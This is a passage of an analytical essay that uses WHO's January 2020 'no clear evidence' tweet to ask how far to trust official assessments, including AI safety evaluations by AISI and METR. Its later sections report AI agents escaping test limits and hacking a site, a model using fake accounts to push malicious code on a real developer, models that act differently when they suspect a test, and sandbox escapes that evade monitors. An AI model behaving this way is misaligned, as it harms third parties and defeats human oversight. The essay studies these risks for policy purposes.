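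WHO's tweet doesn't exactly fit either case, because Chinese investigators had looked for transmission, but not very well. Alexander's remedy would still have improved the tweet. "No clear evidence either way" would have fairly summarized what WHO knew on 14 January and been harder to mistake for reassurance.

Alexander's follow-up, *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, gives an example of the alternative. After a study failed to find that the Omicron variant was less lethal, the *Financial Times* published the kind of article he had complained about. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability that Omicron was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, then later rose to 80%. The initial fall implies that forecasters treated the study's result as weak evidence, about one and a half times as likely if Omicron was no milder.

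Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist blogger, thought Alexander was too kind. In *Law of No Evidence* he proposed that any claim of "no evidence" is itself "evidence of bullshit", and called the phrase a weapon for controlling what people may think. He compared it to the rules of a criminal court, which deliberately ignores some facts to avoid jailing innocent people, even if some guilty people go free. A detective who knows who committed the crime still knows it after an acquittal. Several commenters disagreed that the phrase is a deliberate weapon. They thought people who use it are confused about how science works, want to sound serious, or fear punishment for a judgement that turns out wrong. The *Guardian*'s account of the worried official behind the tweet fits their explanation much better than Mowshowitz's.

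Neither Alexander's 2020 essay nor Mowshowitz's post relies on the tweet. Alexander's complaint against WHO in 2020 was about masks. He thought that doctors had seen many sensible-seeming treatments turn out to be harmful, and so had learned to treat "not proven in good trials" as "doesn't work". A commenter on *Heuristic*, a LessWrong post about replacing "no evidence" with "no reason", likewise attributed WHO's trouble to its belief in evidence-based medicine.

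A case study on the EA Forum applies this argument directly to human-to-human transmission, though it discusses WHO's delay in general and does not quote the tweet. It compares how a scientist and a risk manager would respond to the same data in January 2020. The scientist's null hypothesis is that the virus does not spread between people and, wary of false alarms, the scientist does nothing until conclusive evidence arrives. The risk manager starts from the opposite hypothesis, which amounts to adopting the precautionary presumption. On this account, a risk manager would have acted on 1 January, while WHO's scientists were still "sitting on their hands" three weeks later. The case study claims that the outbreak could have been a tenth or a thirtieth of the size, which roughly matches an outbreak that triples every week and so grows 9 times larger in two weeks and 27 times larger in three.

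WHO acted while it waited, contrary to the claim that it did nothing. It told hospitals on 10 January to take precautions against transmission, Van Kerkhove warned reporters on the 14th, and a regional office announced evidence of limited transmission on the 19th. The hospital guidance followed the approach of the case study's risk manager, while WHO's travel advice, also issued on 10 January, was closer to the scientist's. WHO was therefore using both defaults for different audiences, and the case study's complaint is fair only about what it told travellers and governments.

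The arithmetic also assumes that an earlier announcement would have slowed the virus. The case study cites as evidence a flurry of border controls after WHO's mission confirmed transmission on 22 January. But most of the infections were then in China, whose government had its own information about them, and the Independent Panel found that most other governments wasted February even after WHO had declared an international public health emergency.

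The standard complaint about the precautionary principle also applies to the risk manager's rule that "if it is possible, then you must prepare for it". Almost any unexplained cluster of pneumonia could be the start of a pandemic, and the rule doesn't settle how much to prepare for each one.

Alexander's 2020 essay comes closer to weighing the probability against the consequences. He had once surveyed a rationalist forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Regular users, many of whom had paid for it, gave it a 12% chance of working, and a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. The groups gave similar odds but disagreed about whether such a chance was worth paying for. He thought the same was true of the coronavirus, and that a journalist who privately put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10% should have made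 that the headline. His model was the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible and told people to stock up, which was the right advice even though her forecast was wrong.

However, someone who says only that something might happen is hard to prove wrong. Alexander also praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who in 2014 had warned about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of up to a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. He did not count this against her, because warnings like hers may have helped to contain the disease and she had said only that it might be very bad. That is reasonable, but the case against official bodies depends heavily on which failure people remember. A critic who based it on 2014 would accuse them of raising false alarms. A fair test of deference would include false alarms and correct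 reassurances as well as January 2020, and none of these writers offers one.

### Repeating an interested source

Critics who blame the WHO for trusting Beijing cite the tweet, as in *How China Deceived the WHO*, the article that reports Xiao Qiang's reaction. The EA Forum case study touches on the same idea when it contrasts the official reports with the cases turning up abroad.

Of the three arguments, this one fits the episode best. WHO's staff were complaining in private that China was withholding data on the same question about which WHO was reassuring people. The advice that follows from the argument is also easy to apply. Before relying on an official finding, a reader can ask who supplied it, what they would lose by reporting the opposite, and whether the official body could check it. Readers of the tweet could have done this because it named the Chinese authorities as its source,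 but readers of the opening summary of WHO's 12 January notice could not, because it presented the same claim as WHO's own.

### The hantavirus outbreak of 2026

In May 2026 some of the same people had the same argument about a different virus. On 2 May Britain notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness aboard the MV *Hondius*, a Dutch cruise ship. The cause was Andes virus, a South American hantavirus that people usually catch from rodents. It is the only hantavirus known to spread between people, usually through close and prolonged contact. WHO rated the risk to the general public as low, according to Particle.news' *WHO Lowers Hondius Hantavirus Tally to 10 Cases, Confirms 3 Deaths*.

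On 4 May, Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, opened a market on whether there would be a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens, so traders read a price of eight cents as a probability of 8%. Records of the first days differ, perhaps because they sampled a volatile price at different hours. *Why is the Polymarket hantavirus pandemic probability changing?* (OutbreakWatch, 2026) gives a peak of 38%, while *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (Orrery, 2026) gives 35%.

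| Date (2026) | Market | Price of "yes" | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 May | Polymarket | 3.5% at opening | OutbreakWatch |
| 5 May | Polymarket | 38% | OutbreakWatch |
| 7 May | Polymarket | 8% or 9% | Orrery; OutbreakWatch |
| About 8 May | Manifold (play money) | 8%, then 4% | LessWrong thread |
| About 8 May | Polymarket | 10% | LessWrong thread |

The thread was on *Matrice Jacobine's Shortform*, a LessWrong page. One commenter had scored the outbreak 4 out of 14 on a checklist of pandemic warning signs and put the chance of a pandemic below 1%. Others welcomed the markets' 8% as a quick, usable number. A defender of WHO asked what that number added, given that WHO's top epidemiologist had already said there would be no pandemic. Someone replied that she had led WHO's response at the start of COVID-19, "where she proved untrustworthy".

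She was Maria Van Kerkhove, who had spoken more candidly about human-to-human transmission than WHO did in its tweet the same day, although she had also wrongly ruled out sustained transmission. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the tweet. The defender assumed that the complaint was about Van Kerkhove's statement in June 2020 that people without symptoms rarely passed on the virus, which she had to qualify the next day. Another user answered that the complaint was about many failures by WHO and the CDC, and offered to bet $1,000 against the defender's $20,000 that there would be a pandemic. Accepting would have been worth about $790 on average to anyone who put the chance of a pandemic at 1%. The defender refused, objecting that such bets help to turn markets into an authority and that declining one shouldn't discredit an argument.

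The markets were less independent of WHO than this exchange suggests. They would settle on whether WHO itself called the outbreak a pandemic, and OutbreakWatch reports that the price fell to 9% after WHO's director-general said that this was not the next COVID. Many traders seem to have been deferring to WHO. The low prices also can't be read literally as probabilities. Manifold had promised to settle its market the same way as Polymarket's, yet one stood at 4% and the other at 10%. At 10%, a trader certain that there would be no pandemic could earn about 11%, but only by leaving the money there until the end of December. Few people will do that for a much smaller return, so the price of an unlikely event tends to stay too high.

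WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, and ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026) reported no new cases since 25 May. WHO (2026) gave a final count of 13 cases, 12 confirmed and one probable, with three deaths. All 13 people had been aboard the ship.

WHO's defenders were right about the outcome, but one outcome is very weak evidence about whom to trust. Suppose WHO's reassurance implied a 1% chance of a pandemic and the market's price implied 8%. The absence of a pandemic was then 99% likely under WHO's forecast and 92% likely under the market's, which favours WHO by a factor of only about 1.08 (0.99/0.92). It would take 32 such outbreaks in a row, none of them becoming a pandemic, to favour WHO by ten to one.

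The response also affected the result, and CIDRAP's *International public health response helped contain Andes hantavirus outbreak* gives it part of the credit. Health authorities quarantined and monitored 317 high-risk contacts and worked as if the virus might be airborne. WHO was therefore telling the public that the risk was low while health authorities acted on the precautionary presumption, which is close to what the Independent Panel had wanted in 2020. WHO also had advantages it had lacked then. Scientists had studied Andes virus for decades, the people at risk were mostly on one ship, and the governments involved were sending WHO their data. Its good call in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust it when a government is withholding information.

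## Applying the lesson to official assessments of AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what the pandemic implied for AI. In a slow takeoff, AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from early systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Governments had the same chances with the coronavirus and wasted most of them. They had not drawn general lessons from SARS, many did not stock up on protective equipment or tests in February 2020, and in March some articles were still calling the virus no worse than flu. Krakovna described the post as "fairly speculative".

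One reader objected to the comparison, saying the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff than a slow one. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested that the response in 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation in earlier years resembled a slow one. Another commenter expected different institutions to fail over AI, but from the same habit of using the one tool they know to justify their jobs.

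This argument is about early 2020 in general and would hold even if the WHO had never posted its tweet, because the wasted month came after the WHO had declared an international emergency. The tweet raises the narrower question of how far to believe an official body when it reports that it has not found a danger. For AI, the answer depends on who holds the evidence and whether the official body can examine it.

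### Who holds the evidence

Some bodies that advise governments on AI rely only on published research. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to synthesise existing research. Neither group tests AI models or can make a company hand over data. WHO was better placed in one respect, because the IHR obliged China to answer its questions.

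Both bodies must also avoid telling governments what to do. The UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. In 2021 the Independent Panel complained that WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading. An AI assessor working under these rules can't give that kind of advice, even if its members are very worried, and can only describe the evidence and let each government decide what to assume.

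The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does its own testing, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. It is therefore much better informed than WHO was on 14 January 2020, when WHO had no investigators of its own in Wuhan. But AISI tests only what companies choose to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

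The dependence on goodwill worries some members of Parliament. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institute itself wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

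Outside evaluators can have even less access. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's text, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. WHO was in a similar position in January 2020, when it judged an outbreak from the Chinese government's account of it. The important difference is that METR disclosed these conditions at the top of its review. It also stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing, that the conclusions had not changed, and that it expected different terms in future.

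An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid false alarms, because a company that feels wronged can stop cooperating. WHO's staff had the same worry about Beijing. In the White House episode, a foreign government, rather than the developer, interrupted the assessor's access, even though there had been no false alarm. WHO did not face that complication in Wuhan.

### What a reassuring test is worth

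Even an assessor with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a related problem, catching AI agents that misbehave. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to catch them are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

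Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. A faulty model misbehaves in one run out of ten, but never when it suspects it is being tested. A sound model never misbehaves. The institute runs the model 100 times and sees no misbehavior.

If a faulty model never suspects a test, it would pass all 100 runs only about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9 to the power of 100), so the government can practically rule out the fault. If the model suspects a test in 96 runs, only the other four can reveal the fault. A faulty model would then pass 66% of the time (0.9 to the power of 4), so 100 good results lower the chance that this one is faulty only from 20% to 14%.

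The example assumes the worst about those 96 runs, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the change in behaviour. It examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5.

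If the example uses 43% instead of 96%, there are 57 informative runs, a faulty model would pass about once in 400 attempts, and a clean result leaves less than a 0.1% chance of a fault. The two percentages come from different tests, so neither is a better estimate of what the other measures. But the same clean result could be nearly worthless or very reassuring, depending on how often suspicion changes the model's behavior and in which direction. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on either point.

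Even the second calculation is too generous if the model tends to suspect a test when a scenario offers it an obvious chance to do harm. The 57 unsuspecting runs would then be mostly ones in which a faulty model had little opportunity to misbehave. Running the test more times would not help much, because it would miss the same behaviour each time. Chinese investigators had a related problem when they looked for cases in the wrong places, but their observation did not change how the virus spread.

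Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher makes a much stronger claim, arguing that developers are losing the ability to learn how models would behave if nobody were watching or controlling them, and that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If that is right, test results could become more reassuring while the danger grows.

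A model's suspicion that it is being tested does much less to excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer who had nothing to do with the test to approve malicious code.

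In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. A model that suspects it is being tested may only be pretending to behave well, but bad behaviour still shows what it is willing to do on a weak justification.

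### The alarms the institute has raised

AISI's record in 2026 would have surprised someone who took literally the first version of the argument against deference, that official bodies are unreliable and tend to reassure. That spring, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level, again on an undefended network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

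In December the institute published another alarming result from the same monitoring research as the 96% figure. Its researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach and do. A monitoring program checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, 凤凰网 reports, against less than 15% for earlier models. The institute also disclosed that it had tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, that the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Readers therefore had the information to judge how serious the finding was and how far to discount it, which WHO's tweet did not provide.

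This is good evidence that an official body can raise an alarm, but it is limited in two ways. First, hacking ability is comparatively easy to demonstrate. A model might hide what it can do, but it can't complete a 32-step attack by luck, so a positive result is convincing even if the model detects that it is being tested. The institute's tests are probably much better at finding a dangerous ability than at showing that a model will not misuse it. Second, the December findings agreed with what developers had found themselves. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each reported that a recent model of theirs is harder to monitor. The institute's independence would face a harder test if it had doubts about a model and the company was reassuring.

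Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like the July one. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. In January 2020, WHO staff voiced their doubts about Chinese information only in internal meetings.

The institute has also been blunt with its own government. Its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the institute had found that the length of hacking task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

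*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques "can ensure the safety of more capable systems". The wording is close to WHO's, but the institute reported a lack of evidence of safety rather than of danger, which is the precautionary presumption in practice. As with WHO's sentence, it matters how hard anyone has looked for the evidence. The letter partly addresses this by adding that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has checked.

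### How much evidence to wait for

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policies which commit a government heavily should have to meet a high standard of evidence about the risk. This is reasonable, because a government that misunderstands a danger can choose rules that do nothing about it, slow down useful work and are hard to repeal. They also want governments to study how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools, since a chatbot that repeats what is in a library book adds little.

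Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because evidence is easiest to collect about harms that have already happened and that someone has been free to study. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They propose that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, having independent assessors examine them, making companies report incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

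The historical argument is weaker than the practical one. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right, but someone could also list technologies that governments restricted over fears that proved unfounded. A call for more evidence can also be sincere, even if others find it useful for their own ends. But the case for the evidence-gathering rules does not depend on this history. It requires only weighing the burden of a measure against the probable loss without it, as in January 2020. Weak evidence can justify a duty to report incidents because the burden is small. A ban on training larger models is far more burdensome, so it needs much stronger evidence or a much larger loss to avert.

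The two camps are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency from companies and better early warning. The camps mainly disagree about what governments should do if the evidence is still unclear when they have to make expensive decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in a poor rule, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes the dilemma without resolving it, as its rules require.

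### Trusting officials less, or giving them more access

One policy conclusion from January 2020 is to rely less on official bodies, but for AI that leaves the problem of what to rely on instead. Outsiders could work out that Wuhan was hiding a large outbreak because infected travellers turned up in other countries, where Chinese officials didn't control the data. An AI company's unreleased models leave far less evidence outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face did leave some, because it reached another company's systems, but outsiders can't count on every failure being so visible. Independent evaluators such as METR may be more willing than officials to criticise, but they too need the companies' permission to see anything new.

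Outsiders can still read official and company reports carefully, as cheema did with Anthropic's. These readers benefit most from the other policy conclusion, giving assessors independent access and requiring them to state what they could not check. Access would address the problem WHO had in Wuhan, and the requirement to state limits would have improved WHO's tweet even without access.

Some AI assessors already do this voluntarily, as in METR's account of its conditions. In a study of models that cheat on its tests, AISI told readers to treat its figures as "lower-bound estimates", because the program it used to spot cheating may have missed some. If the practice stays voluntary, an assessor may drop the caveats when they are most awkward, such as when it is trying to keep a company or a government cooperating.

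Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover part of this. Burnham wants countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. As set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it has four parts:

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
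- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third parts address WHO's difficulty, since it had neither prompt information nor a right to inspect. But the announcement does not propose any penalty for a developer that refuses, and for now Burnham is only asking companies to be transparent. The IHR were a binding treaty with deadlines, and WHO still could not get the data it wanted. A compact of principles would probably do less unless countries turned it into law. The announcement also does not mention a duty on the assessors to report the limits of their own checks. Such a duty would be easier to adopt than any of the four parts and would not need any company's consent.

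### Where the analogy fails

In January 2020, somebody could quickly find out whether the virus spread between people. Chinese doctors had the patients, epidemiologists knew how to trace infections, and within about two weeks of WHO's tweet a study of one family had made such transmission hard to deny. Better access would have given WHO the answer sooner.

Many questions about AI can't be answered from a developer's own records. For example, researchers have no agreed test for whether a model would turn against its developers if it had the chance. An inspector with complete access to Anthropic would learn what Anthropic knows, including how its models behave in tests, but might still be unable to rule out the danger. Independent access therefore helps more when a company conceals a known risk than when nobody can measure the risk.

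The difference also makes the precautionary presumption more burdensome. The evidence needed to lift it for the coronavirus could have arrived in weeks, but the presumption might never end for a risk with no agreed test. A precaution that is a small burden for a month can become a large one over ten years, so its supporters need to say what result would persuade them to lift it.

Predictions about AI are also harder to check than predictions about outbreaks. A forecaster who warned of a pandemic in February 2020 was right by March, and WHO's reassurance about the hantavirus in 2026 had proved correct within two months. Someone who warns that advanced AI will escape human control can say, after each year in which it doesn't, that the models are not yet capable enough, while someone who is reassuring can cite the same year as support. Claims about AI's hacking ability are easier to check, because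 the institute can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in.
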